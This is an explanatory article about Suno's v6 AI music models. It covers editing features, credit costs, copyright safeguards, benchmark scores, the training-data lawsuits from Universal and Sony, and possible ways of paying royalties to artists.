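A Pro subscriber who wants a song about leaving a city at night can type a description in Simple Mode and get two versions. This step has changed least, because Simple Mode already worked this way before v6. Users who wanted more control used Advanced Mode, which has separate settings for lyrics, style and the singer's voice. Suno says v6 can take much more of that detail from the description itself, including musicians' terms for vocals, instruments and song structure. Digimuziek's *Suno v6* (2026), an article on a Dutch music site, warned experienced users that they would have to relearn how to write prompts.

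Next, she decides the chorus is too thin. She types one of Suno's own examples, "Change the chorus so it's sung by a gospel choir", and v6 makes a new chorus while keeping the rest. Suno already had a tool for redoing part of a song, called Replace Section, so Roo Knows overstates the change when it describes this as the end of regenerating a whole track to fix eight seconds. To use Replace Section, though, the user had to know it existed, open the editor and mark the passage. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, v6 now chooses the tool itself in Simple Mode.

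She then changes one word of the lyrics. Suno's example replaces "love" with "light", which is easy because both words have one syllable and fit the same note. A longer word would need a different rhythm, and Suno does not explain how v6 handles that. With earlier models, correcting a word meant regenerating at least the surrounding passage, which could also change the melody or the singer's delivery.

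The fourth step saves the most work. She likes a guitar riff in the song, so she writes, "Sample the riff at 0:45, isolate the guitar, build a beat around it". Suno's models produce a song as a single sound wave, so the software has to separate the guitar from everything else before it can generate matching drums. Previously she would have split the song into stems, cut out the riff in an audio editor and used it to start a new piece. Suno Studio let users work with stems on a timeline, but only Premier subscribers had it. In *Suno v6*, a launch commentary for the music technology site Gearnews, Schmahl called sampling the best new function. Free users may be unable to complete this step because their plan has no stem separation.

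Finally, she adds a photograph of the city and a voice memo in which she hums a tune. Both types of input predate v6. Suno's App Store listing from May 2026 mentioned images, videos and hummed melodies, although Roo Knows calls video the "genuinely new input" in v6. v6 improves on this by letting one prompt combine several sources, including Suno songs and whole playlists, with instructions for using each. She could, for example, ask for the vocals from one of her songs over the drums from another.

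Brody conceded that dragging a waveform is quicker than describing a cut at an exact beat, Roo Knows reports. Suno has kept its manual tools for such precise edits and expanded them in August with Studio 2.0, which added audio effects and support for MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound. Studio 2.0 also has a chat window where users can request new stems or plugins, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*.

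Brody declined to tell Engadget how the new models work, so it is unclear whether v6 copies the unedited parts of a song exactly or generates a close imitation of them. The difference would matter to a producer who has already mixed the verse and only wants a new chorus.

### Credits and controls

Each standard request costs 10 credits and produces two songs, as with v5.5. If Suno charges the same for edits, the five steps above would use 50 credits, which is 2 per cent of a Pro subscriber's monthly allowance or a free user's full daily allowance. Most people will need several attempts at some steps. Prompts with many images or videos cost extra, but the FAQ does not list the amount.

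Users can pay more for Max Mode, which makes v6 put more work into a song. Suno recommends it for songs longer than two minutes, for covers that should stay close to the original, for applying one song's style to another, and for keeping vocals consistent throughout a track. Most pop songs are longer than two minutes, so Suno is recommending the more expensive mode for a normal full-length song. Its statement that v6 costs no more than v5.5 is true only of the standard mode.

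The newsletter Roo Knows reports that Max Mode uses twice as many credits, which would cut a Pro subscriber's maximum from 500 songs a month to 250. It still considers the mode almost free because Pro subscribers can download only 20 songs a month. That is true for someone who usually likes one of the first few results, but someone who needs 20 attempts per song would run out of credits after about six songs.

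The Variety slider rewrites the user's style prompt before v6 makes the song. At zero, it leaves the prompt unchanged. According to Roo Knows, a Japanese reviewer who tested v6 on launch day recommended switching the slider off because the rewritten prompts were shorter and weaker than the originals. The slider is more likely to help beginners, who have less to lose from a rewrite. Before v6, Advanced Mode had two other sliders, one for how strange a song should be and one for how closely it should match the style description.

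Subscribers can also create a custom model by fine-tuning v6, which means training it further on a small set of their own songs. According to Roo Knows, this costs 100 credits, takes a few minutes and requires at least six songs, and a subscriber can have up to three custom models at once. The models are private, and users must own the music they upload.

Subscription credits expire each month. In May, 500 extra credits cost 4 dollars, twice the price per credit of the Pro plan with monthly billing. A subscriber who runs out can also wait for 50 free credits a day, according to Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?*, but CostBench reports that subscribers get no daily credits.

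Roo Knows found that extra downloads cost 2.99 dollars each on 3 September, with no discount for packs of five or ten. At that price, Premier costs less than Pro for a subscriber on monthly billing who wants 27 or more downloads a month.

### What happened to the old models

Users keep the songs they made with the retired models, but v6 now makes every new cover, extension or remaster of them. If someone made two verses with v5 and now adds a third with v6, the voice or the sound of the instruments may change when the third verse begins. Repeating an old prompt won't restore the old sound, because v6 responds to prompts differently.

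Suno has automatically moved custom models made with v5.5 to v6. Fine-tuning adjustments made to one model do not simply carry over to another, so Suno presumably fine-tuned v6 on each user's tracks. A subscriber who built a custom model to keep an album's sound consistent may find that songs made after the move sound different from the earlier ones.

Suno offers no way to return to its older models. Its FAQ refers people who preferred one to a tutorial on getting similar results from v6. Suno's help pages explain only what users can and cannot do, so it is unclear whether Suno deleted the old models or just withdrew access to them.

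### Safeguards

When someone asks for a song in the style of a named singer, Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics, according to *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026), published a month before v6 launched. A request for a famous soul singer might become a request for a powerful voice over slow piano. Suno also left artists' names out of the descriptions attached to its training recordings so that its models would not learn to connect a name with a sound. Axios reported at the launch that Suno still blocks direct requests to imitate a known song.

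This safeguard only filters out names. A user can still describe a singer's distinctive voice, tempo and instruments, and the result may resemble the singer.

Uploads need a different check, because a user could submit a famous recording and ask v6 to rework it. Suno screens uploaded audio and lyrics with help from outside companies, including Audible Magic and Musixmatch. Audible Magic specializes in audio fingerprinting. Its software reduces a recording to a compact pattern, based for example on which frequencies are strongest at each moment, and searches a database of known recordings for the same pattern. If it finds a match, Suno can refuse the upload.

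A fingerprint search cannot find a recording that isn't in its database, so it protects a major label's catalogue better than an unknown musician's demo. It may also miss a user's own performance of someone else's song, which is a new recording of an existing composition. Musixmatch's Sentinel checks for existing lyrics and compositions, so it can catch some of these performances.

Suno announced that it would watermark and fingerprint songs that leave the site. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the audio that a detector can read but listeners cannot hear. For fingerprinting, Suno would calculate a fingerprint for each song and store it in a database, without changing the file. A distributor could then check whether an incoming track matched. The European Commission (2026) made the same distinction in a study of AI-generated audio, describing watermarking as a way to mark a file and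 fingerprinting as a way to identify it. A watermark can also carry information about a song, while a fingerprint is useful only to someone with access to the database.

Shulman said these tools would be durable and resistant to tampering. He did not name the watermarking technology or give any test results, so outsiders cannot judge how well the watermark survives when a song is sped up, slowed down, cut up or mixed with other sounds. Suno Studio is a particularly hard case because Premier subscribers can export separate stems and mix them with new material elsewhere. A watermark would have to be readable in each stem and in the new mix.

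Suno planned to introduce the marks within weeks of its August announcement, and Roo Knows reports that every v6 song carries them. According to Music Business Worldwide, the EU's AI Act also requires generative services to put machine-readable marks in their output, and services already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

Suno relies on its staff to catch abuses that software cannot easily recognise. Its community guidelines ban using a person's voice without permission and presenting deceptive audio as real. Shulman said a trust and safety team looks for violations and investigates users' reports, with penalties ranging from a warning to a permanent ban.

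### How good the songs are

In its August update on downloads, Suno said its coming models were better than anything it had released "on every metric we've ever measured", but it did not publish the metrics or the scores. At launch, Shulman claimed that v6-mini gives better and faster results than the free models on any other music platform. Brody told Engadget that users could listen to a new song within seconds of writing a prompt.

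The best independent evidence comes from blind listening tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Evaluators choose which of two songs made from the same prompt they prefer, without knowing which model made which. They must listen to at least 10 seconds of each. The company also adjusts the songs to similar loudness so that one can't win just by being louder, according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

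The votes give each model an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, if one model scores *d* points more than another, listeners should prefer it in a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons. The table applies this formula to selected early-November scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, the ranking for songs with vocals.

| Model | Score | Expected share preferring v6 |
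|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | – |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 52% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 56% |
| Google's Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 63% |
| ElevenLabs' Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 68% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 70% |

Suno has the two highest-rated models, but its lead is modest. Listeners would prefer Mureka's song to v6's in 44 of 100 comparisons. Each Suno score is based on about 3,000 samples and has a margin of error of 18 points either way, so the order of v6 and v6-mini is uncertain. V6-mini outranks every rival on the list, paid or free, which supports Shulman's claim about its quality, but the test did not measure speed.

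It also suggests that better sound is a weak reason to subscribe, since listeners could barely tell the free model and the flagship apart on songs made from a single prompt. Subscribers also get the right to use their songs commercially, more downloads and more ways to edit.

The ranking does not include v6-wild or v5.5, the model v6 replaced, so it does not show whether v6 is better than v5.5. In late September v5.5 had 1171 points on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, which did not include v6. That score is not comparable with v6's 1144, because the two rankings use different scales and types of music.

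Applied to the older ranking, the same formula implies that listeners would prefer v5 to v4.5 about 60 per cent of the time, and v5.5 to v5 about 55 per cent. If v6 improved by a similar amount, someone comparing a handful of songs could easily miss it. According to Roo Knows, the Japanese reviewer could not clearly tell v6 from v5.5, which is compatible with a small improvement or none. The question is harder to settle now that v5.5 is retired, because testers can no longer give it new prompts and have to rely on songs it has already made.

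The same reviewer found v6-mini surprisingly strong for a free model, in line with the listening tests, but considered about half of the songs from v6-wild unusable. These are one person's impressions, reported secondhand, but the v6-wild failure rate fits Suno's description of that model as unpredictable. A musician looking for ideas might accept it more readily than someone who wants a finished song.

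Artificial Analysis tests only songs that a model generates in one pass from a text prompt, and it limits user-submitted prompts to 200 characters. It does not test whether v6 can replace a chorus without changing the verse, or isolate a guitar cleanly. Engadget and MusicRadar described these functions at launch but did not measure how often they work.

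## What v6 was trained on

Suno says it trained v6 without any data from Universal or Sony. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG* (2026), Jack Brody said the company built the model "entirely from scratch" on different data from earlier versions. He said the data combined music licensed from partners with data from users. In his view, what Suno's staff had learned about users' tastes and about designing better models mattered most.

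The interviewer asked how a model could improve without Universal's and Sony's recordings. Brody replied that much of what makes a model better comes from outside its training data, including its architecture and tuning based on preferences. Shulman had made a similar argument before v6, when he ranked preference data above model size. The argument is also convenient for Suno, which has no licence from either label, because it implies that the company can do without them.

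The Next Web noted at the launch that Suno had not said which catalogues it used, how much material they contained or how it trained the model. Suno has also not disclosed what share of v6's training data is licensed music, so it could be nearly all of the data or a small part. The size of Warner's catalogue gives only an upper limit on how much music Warner supplied, because Brody said that Warner chose which music to hand over.

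Suno told the Boston court that building its service had required "tens of millions" of recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. BMG represents a little over 3 million songs and recordings, less than a sixth of even 20 million. Unless Warner supplied a very large number, v6 probably started with far less licensed music than the old models had unlicensed music. Suno may have managed with less, or it may have made up the difference with something else, most obviously songs made by its own users.

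### What "from scratch" means

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters. Developers often save time by starting from an older model's parameters instead, which keeps much of what the older model learned. If Suno trained v6 from scratch, v6 did not directly inherit any parameters that Suno had adjusted using Universal's recordings.

A model is trained from scratch if it starts from random numbers, whatever data it learns from. The phrase would also apply to a model trained on millions of songs made by v5.

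Brody did not say whether "from scratch" included the software that compresses audio for Suno's models. Such software is usually a trained model too, so if Suno kept an older version, v6 would depend on a component trained on the old recordings. That would matter less than reusing the music model, since a compressor mostly learns how to represent sound in general.

Engadget took his description of the data as different to mean that Suno had never used it before. That is unlikely to be true of all the data, because Warner had sued Suno for training on its recordings and later licensed its music to the company. Some of the same recordings may well be in both the old and new training data, the only change being that Suno now has permission to use them.

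Universal's and Sony's recordings are also easier to exclude than their compositions. Both companies own large music publishers, and Warner's singers often record songs by writers signed to those publishers. If Warner gave Suno such a recording, Suno would still need the publisher's permission to use the song. Brody did not say whether Suno or Warner had removed such recordings.

### Whose music was in v6 at launch

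Reports differ on which partners' music v6 was trained on. Engadget quoted Brody saying that the data included licensed material from "our partners", and Suno named Warner, BMG and Believe as the companies it had worked with. Axios reported that Suno had trained v6 on Warner's music and was now adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Suno also told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music.

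The dates of the deals support Axios's account. Suno and Believe announced their deal one day before v6 launched, and Suno's deal with BMG was four weeks old at launch. Collecting recordings, preparing them and training a model on them normally takes longer than four weeks, so Warner's was probably the only licensed catalogue that Suno used throughout v6's development.

To add BMG's music, Suno has to train v6 further and then replace the version that subscribers use, because a model does not contain a library of files that Suno could add to. The v6 of December may therefore have been trained on a different mix of music than the v6 of 9 September.

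### What Suno means by user data

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. The answer did not cover songs that users had generated with the older models.

Less than two weeks later, Suno described the data more broadly in its reply to a new lawsuit by Universal and Sony. According to Schwarzkopp's *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (2026), in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, Suno said v6 had learned from licensed content, from interactions including its community's contributions and preference signals, and from its team's accumulated knowledge. *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, translated "contributions" as users' creations. "Contributions" could refer to prompts, lyrics, uploaded recordings or finished songs.

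Suno's terms of service would allow it to use any of these. The version in force since 3 September gives Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over "any and all Content", which includes both what users submit and what Suno generates for them. The terms let Suno use this content to improve its AI models. Under another clause, Suno needs no further permission to train models on users' submissions.

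The terms cover only what Suno is allowed to do, so they are consistent with both the narrow and the broad description. Suno has confirmed that it used preferences and denied that it used uploaded audio. Its statements don't settle whether it used generated songs.

### How preference training works

Suno has not published its method of preference training. The standard method, which developers also use for chatbots, has two stages.

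In the first stage, the developer trains a separate model, called a reward model, to give each song a score. The scores should predict which of two songs a user will choose. If song A has the score *r*A and song B has the score *r*B, the usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If song A scores 3 and song B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. This is the predicted share of users who would choose A.

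The training software then compares this prediction with a user's actual choice and corrects the scores, with larger corrections when the choice was unexpected.

| Score gap in A's favour | Expected share choosing A | Relative correction if the user chooses A | Relative correction if the user chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
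| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This is the same formula that the listening tests use for Elo ratings, on a different scale. A gap of 1 on this scale equals about 174 Elo points, so v6's 42-point lead over Mureka is a gap of about 0.24.

In the second stage, the developer adjusts the music model to produce high-scoring songs more often. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, because a model trained only for high scores might make nearly the same song every time. In the ideal case, the adjustment multiplies the odds of one kind of song against another by exp(score gap / penalty strength).

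For example, an untuned model might sing clearly in half of its songs and mumble in the other half. If clear singing scores 1 point higher, tuning with a penalty strength of 1 raises the odds of clear singing from even to about 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent of songs. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the model would sing clearly in 88 per cent of songs. The weaker tuning, at a strength of 1, resembles Brody's account of v6-wild.

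Under this formula, preference training changes how often a model makes each kind of song it can already make. If v6 could not produce the sound of a sitar at all, it would have to learn the sound from audio, because users' choices alone would not teach it.

### The claim that v6 still depends on the old recordings

Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September 2026, nine days after the launch, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They argue, in part, that training a new model on the output of an infringing one only disguises the infringement. They say the value of their recordings passed into Suno's old models, then into the songs those models made, and finally into v6.

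*Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which the labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They also allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, a technique for training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned.

The public evidence that Suno trained v6 on songs made by its earlier models comes mainly from Suno's own descriptions. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said on a Billboard podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. If Schwarzkopp's paraphrase is accurate, this remark is the best public evidence, but it is ambiguous because engineers can also build on a model's outputs by studying its mistakes. Begeek reports that the labels also rely on Suno's statement that v6 learned from users' interactions, which they take to include songs made by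 the old models.

Suno called the allegations fundamentally wrong in fact and law. Schwarzkopp concluded that Suno had confirmed training v6 on old outputs, but the statement he quotes does not confirm this. In its formal answer of 20 October, Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube, denied that this was unlawful and denied the labels' remaining allegations, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). This general denial does not show whether Suno disputes the labels' account of how v6 was made or only their claim that it was made illegally.

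The "poisoned tree" metaphor comes from US criminal procedure, where courts can exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no rule that everything made with the help of an infringing copy automatically infringes too. To prove that v6 itself infringes, the labels would normally have to show that Suno copied protected parts of their recordings in making it.

In their first lawsuit, the labels said they were not alleging that Suno's songs infringe unless discovery showed that the songs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. If a song made by v5 does not infringe, it is hard to see why training v6 on that song would copy one of Universal's recordings. US law also allows people to imitate the sound of a recording if they make the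 sounds themselves.

The labels might have more success claiming a share of v6's profits. US copyright owners can seek profits that result from an infringement. If a court found that Suno infringed copyright by training its old models, the labels could argue that some of v6's income resulted from that infringement, even if v6 contains nothing of theirs. They would still have to prove the connection, which depends on what Suno carried over from the old models.

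### Preferences from the old models

Suno has already confirmed one link between the generations. Brody told Axios that v6 incorporated technical and preference learnings from earlier models.

A user's preference between two songs is only one bit of information. In September 2025, users generated about 7 million tracks a day, or 3.5 million pairs. Even if they had chosen between every pair, a day of choices would contain less data than five seconds of uncompressed mono audio. A year of choices at that rate would equal about 28 minutes of audio, which is too little to reconstruct a record company's catalogue.

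However, users' choices are useful for training only with the songs they chose between. A reward model has to process both songs in a pair to learn why users preferred one. If Suno trained its reward model on old pairs, that model learned from songs made by the old models, while v6 received only the scores.

Another common method, direct preference optimisation, uses no reward model. The developer trains the music model itself on the pairs, making the chosen song more likely and the rejected one less likely. If Suno used this method with old pairs of v5 songs, it trained v6 on v5's outputs, though it could still accurately say that it used preference data.

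The old recordings could also have influenced the preferences themselves. Suppose v5 was especially good at a certain kind of pop production because it had learned from many of Universal's recordings. Users would have chosen songs in that style more often, and v6 would have learned to favour it. Suno would then benefit commercially from Universal's music, but copyright does not protect a general style.

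This link should also weaken over time. Since September, users have been choosing between pairs of v6 songs, so Suno can gradually replace the old preferences with new ones.

### Training on songs by the old models

Training v6 on songs made by v5 or v5.5 would carry over far more from those models. Suno would train v6 to predict these songs, as it does with human recordings.

Such songs would be attractive training data. Suno already has the prompt and lyrics for each one, whereas someone has to describe an ordinary recording before a model can connect it with words. Suno also knows which songs users preferred. Its users were generating about as many songs in half a day as there are songs and recordings in BMG's catalogue.

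v6 could learn from these songs how the old models made drums, guitars and voices sound. The old models had learned this from human recordings, including Universal's and Sony's, so the labels' claim that value passes from one generation of models to the next is technically plausible. Much of that value would be in musical patterns that nobody owns, such as how a chorus usually builds.

In strict knowledge distillation, a new model learns to match an older model's probabilities, which carry more information than the finished songs. For example, at some point in a song v5 might give a 70 per cent chance to a snare drum, 20 per cent to a tom-tom and 10 per cent to silence. The finished song contains only one of these, but the new model learns from all three probabilities. The labels use the term for v6, but Suno has not said whether it trained v6 on either the older models' songs or their probabilities.

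The labels would have a stronger argument if a model had memorised their songs than if it had only learned general patterns from them. A model has memorised a work if it can reproduce a substantial part of it nearly unchanged. The Munich court that ruled against Suno in July found that this had happened with songs represented by GEMA. Fairly simple prompts repeatedly produced lyrics and melodies identical or very similar to the originals, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The court concluded that the songs continued to exist inside the model.

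According to another law firm, CMS, Suno had argued that its model contained only mathematical patterns and relationships, and the judgment is not final. The ruling predates v6, so it concerns an older model. If the court is right, such a model could have passed protected lyrics and melodies on to v6, but nobody has publicly shown that this happened.

Even rare copies could add up. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 old songs contained a recognisable part of an existing melody, and Suno trained v6 on 10 million old songs, its training data would have included 1,000 such copies. Many would probably come from the same famous songs, because models tend to memorise what appears most often in their training data. That repetition would make v6 more likely to memorise them too. Suno could remove some of the copies before training by checking for known lyrics and melodies, as Musixmatch's Sentinel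 does.

The Munich findings would help songwriters more than they would help Universal and Sony in Boston, because the GEMA case was about compositions and the two labels are suing over recordings. The labels would need to find that v6 reproduces the sounds of a particular performance, not just its melody.

### Users' own lyrics and recordings

Some of what users contribute is unrelated to the old models. A user might write original lyrics or upload a guitar part she recorded at home. If she owns the rights, the terms of service permit Suno to train on her work, and nothing from Universal or Sony needs to be involved.

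Users can license only what they own, so they cannot license the composition in a cover they recorded at home or lyrics by another writer. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it did not use uploaded audio, which would rule out such covers, but it did not mention lyrics.

Songs that combine a user's lyrics with music from an old model are harder to classify. The user may own the words, but her licence to Suno cannot cover a melody the old model copied from someone else. Suno also does not promise in its terms that "any copyright will vest in any Output". A user's permission to train on a generated song may therefore add little to the rights Suno already had.

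### Engineering lessons

Brody gave most of the credit for v6 to research and development, which is the link with the old models that Suno is most willing to discuss. Its engineers learned from earlier versions how to compress audio, design a model that can keep a song coherent for several minutes, and tune it. They did much of that work with models trained on unlicensed recordings.

An engineer can apply these lessons to v6 without training it on any old recordings or generated songs. Copyright protects the expression in a work, not methods or technical knowledge, so the lessons are the weakest of the possible links for a claim that v6 infringes. But they do support the labels' complaint that Suno gained a commercial advantage. A competitor that waited for licences would have had to learn the same lessons later, and without 2 million paying subscribers.

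Trained components are an exception. If Suno reused an audio compressor or a reward model in v6, it carried over knowledge and also the parameters learned from whatever data it had used to train that component.

### Evidence that could settle the question

During discovery, Universal and Sony used Audible Magic's fingerprinting software to search the old models' training data for their recordings. They then asked the court to add 61,026 of those recordings to the case, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches, Music Business Worldwide reported. The same search of v6's training data could test Brody's claim directly, because a confirmed match with a recording that only Universal or Sony controls would contradict it.

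A search for the labels' recordings would probably not detect training on Suno's own outputs, because a generated song is a new recording with a different fingerprint. The labels' experts would have to compare v6's training data with Suno's library of generated songs, or examine records of where each file came from. Fact discovery in the first lawsuit was due to close on 30 September, three weeks after v6 came out, so the second lawsuit is more likely to provide this evidence.

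Disclosure laws could answer some of the questions sooner. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must state whether the data includes copyrighted works, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic (AI-generated) data. If Suno clearly stated that it used no synthetic data for v6, that would be hard to reconcile with training on old AI-generated songs. The law requires only a general summary, which would not identify individual recordings.

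The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models, though a model made only for music may not count as one. The European Commission's template has separate categories for licensed data, user data and synthetic data, which Suno does not clearly distinguish in its public statements.

Experts could also test v6 for memorisation. They might choose 500 recordings that the labels found in the old training data and 500 comparable ones that were not in it, leaving out anything Suno has since licensed. They would then prompt v6 with the lyrics and a description of each recording, generate many songs, and look for close copies. If v6 reproduced ten of the recordings and all ten were from the first group, chance alone would produce that result only about once in a thousand tests.

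The experts would have to check for copied sounds as well as copied melodies, because v6 could have learned a melody that Universal publishes from a cover version by a Warner artist. A copied melody alone would therefore not prove that anything came from the old models. Finding no copies would also be inconclusive, because a model can learn from a recording without being able to reproduce it.

On its website, Suno removes artists' names from prompts and screens lyrics, so a blocked request is not evidence of what v6 has memorised. A reliable test would need direct access to the model with these filters switched off, which Suno would have to grant or a court would have to order.

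## How labels and artists are paid, and the planned fan remixes

Suno began sharing revenue with Warner, BMG and Believe on 9 September 2026, the day it released v6. None of the four companies has published the rates, so outsiders know only part of how subscribers' money reaches musicians.

### From the subscriber to the musician

Suno's Pro plan costs $10 a month with monthly billing. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, Jack Brody said that "a portion of our revenue will be shared with our partners" from launch day. He declined to tell Axios how large the portion is. It is also unclear whether Suno calculates it before or after subtracting computing costs, and whether it includes income from extra downloads.

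Suno then has to split the portion among its partners. It could divide the money by the size of each catalogue, or it could have promised each company a fixed sum or a guaranteed minimum. Music companies often ask digital services for guarantees. A guarantee would pay Warner, for example, even if Suno's subscribers left. Nobody has reported whether any of the three partners has one.

Brody said the partners "are responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital", so Suno pays Warner and Warner decides how much its artists get. Robert Kyncl wrote in the staff note Axios obtained that Warner's artists and songwriters "will share in revenue" from Suno's subscriptions. MusicRadar reported that neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed how much each person will receive or how it will divide the money. Believe has promised to pay artists who consent but hasn't published a formula either.

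How much of Warner's share reaches a singer also depends on her contract. Labels often pay a singer an advance and keep her royalties until they have recovered it. Until then, the Suno money might only reduce the debt shown on her royalty statement. A TuneCore musician usually has no advance to repay. Songwriters depend on their publishers instead, and a session guitarist who played for a flat fee may have no right to royalties.

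The partners also have to decide what to do with any money they receive for Suno's past use of their music. BMG settled its claim over that use for an undisclosed amount, and Warner may have received a payment too. The songwriter Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked in Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) what percentage of a settlement she would get if the song turned up in an AI company's training data. Universal has settled with Udio but not with Suno, so only Warner's and BMG's songwriters could ask the same about Suno's money.

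Suno's terms of service may provide another source of income. Under the terms, "applicable rights holders may also have the right to collect revenue" when users distribute songs on other platforms. If those rights holders include Suno's partners, Warner could earn something each time a v6 song plays on Spotify. That would match Kyncl's demand for payment "on and off platform", but be harder to reconcile with Brody's statements that every song made on Suno is "an original creation" and that paying subscribers own what they generate. The clause may instead refer to ordinary royalties, such as those a user owes a songwriter for releasing a cover of an existing song, whether or not an AI model sang it.

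### Three ways to divide a pool

Streaming services divide part of their subscription income according to how often people play each recording, as Planet Money explained. Suno can't simply copy this method, because nobody plays a Warner recording when v6 makes a song. Suno and its partners have three main alternatives.

They could pay the same amount for every recording in the training data. This needs only a list of recordings, but it would give labels a reason to hand over every outtake and karaoke version they own.

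Payments could be based on how often users choose a particular recording. This works for remixes, because the fan starts from an existing song, but not for ordinary v6 songs that begin with a text prompt, because the user hasn't chosen a recording.

Finally, they could base payments on software estimates of which training recordings most influenced each generated song. In principle, this rewards the musicians whose work Suno's users benefit from, but it depends on the estimates being accurate.

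The following example shows how much the choice matters to one singer. It starts from two real figures, 300 million dollars of annual revenue and 2 million subscribers. All the other figures are assumptions:

- Suno pays 20 per cent of its revenue to rights holders. That makes 60 million dollars a year, or 30 dollars per subscriber.
- Half of this, 30 million dollars, goes to recordings and half to compositions.
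- The training data contains 4 million licensed recordings.
- The singer made 40 of them, and her contract gives her 25 per cent of what her label receives for them.

| Method | Her assumed share of the recordings pool | Her label receives | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of catalogue | 40 of 4 million recordings (0.001%) | 300 dollars | 75 dollars |
| Actual use | 1 in 10,000 uses (0.01%) | 3,000 dollars | 750 dollars |
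| Estimated influence | 0.003% of all influence | 900 dollars | 225 dollars |

Her payment varies by a factor of ten depending on the method, while raising Suno's rate from 20 to 40 per cent would only double it. She earns the most when payment is based on actual use, because she is popular for someone with so few recordings. A composer with 4,000 pieces of background music that nobody wants to remix would prefer the catalogue method, which would bring in 30,000 dollars before his label took its share.

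None of the methods makes the singer rich. Under these assumptions, the average recording earns $7.50 a year however the partners divide the money, so any increase in her payment comes out of someone else's.

A service that pays by use must also choose whether to pool fans' money or divide each fan's money separately. Suppose two fans each contribute 2.50 dollars a month. One makes 4 remixes of a singer's songs, and the other makes 96 remixes of a DJ's. If the service pools the 5 dollars and divides it by the number of remixes, the singer's recordings earn 20 cents. If it divides each fan's money separately, they earn 2.50 dollars. Pooling favours artists whose fans use the service most heavily.

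Cost is a problem for the influence method. In September 2025, Suno's users were generating about 7 million songs a day, or roughly 2.6 billion a year. At that rate, the assumed $60 million comes to 2.3 cents per song, shared among all rights holders. Tracing each song would have to cost far less than that. Suno could trace a random sample instead, but small artists might then appear in it too rarely to be paid fairly.

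### Tracing a song to the recordings behind it

The direct way to measure a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the output changes. Doing that for each of millions of recordings would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect.

Most of their methods use gradients, the adjustments to a model's parameters that would improve its predictions of a given piece of music. The software calculates one gradient for a training recording and another for a generated song. If the two are similar, learning from the recording probably made the model more likely to generate that song, so the recording gets a high score.

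These estimates are still poor. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) examined four methods on a model that writes piano music as notes instead of sound. The model was small enough that other researchers had retrained it many times on random parts of its training data, which gave a true measure of influence to compare with each method's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores ranked the effects perfectly, and 0 would mean they were useless. The best method reached 0.318, and the other three ranged from 0.089 to 0.149.

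Suppose someone removed two different batches of music from the training data and asked the software which removal would affect a given song more. Roughly speaking, with a correlation of 0.318 it would be right about 60 per cent of the time, and with 0.089 about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

No one has a comparable accuracy figure for a large audio model such as v6, because retraining one so many times would cost too much. Han, Panahi and Tatar applied similar methods to a model that generates sound and found that some of the methods ranked the training music in nearly the same order for every piece it generated. Royalties based on those rankings would go to mostly the same musicians whether users asked for heavy metal or a lullaby.

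A later study examined this pattern in four audio models. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, trained the models further on 30,000 ten-second excerpts and had each of them generate 480 pieces. They then split every influence score into three parts:

score = global + group + specific

The global part is a recording's average score across all the generated pieces. The group part is the amount added for a cluster of pieces with similar scores, and the specific part is what remains for one piece. If a recording scores 2.0, 2.2 and 4.8 for three songs, its global score is 3.0. Without a group part, its specific scores are −1.0, −0.8 and 1.8, so it had an unusually strong influence only on the third song. A scheme that used the original scores would pay the recording's owner for all three.

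The global part accounted for 1.4 to 65 per cent of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and the method. Although these percentages describe scores rather than payments, they suggest that companies using different tracing software could pay quite different people for the same songs.

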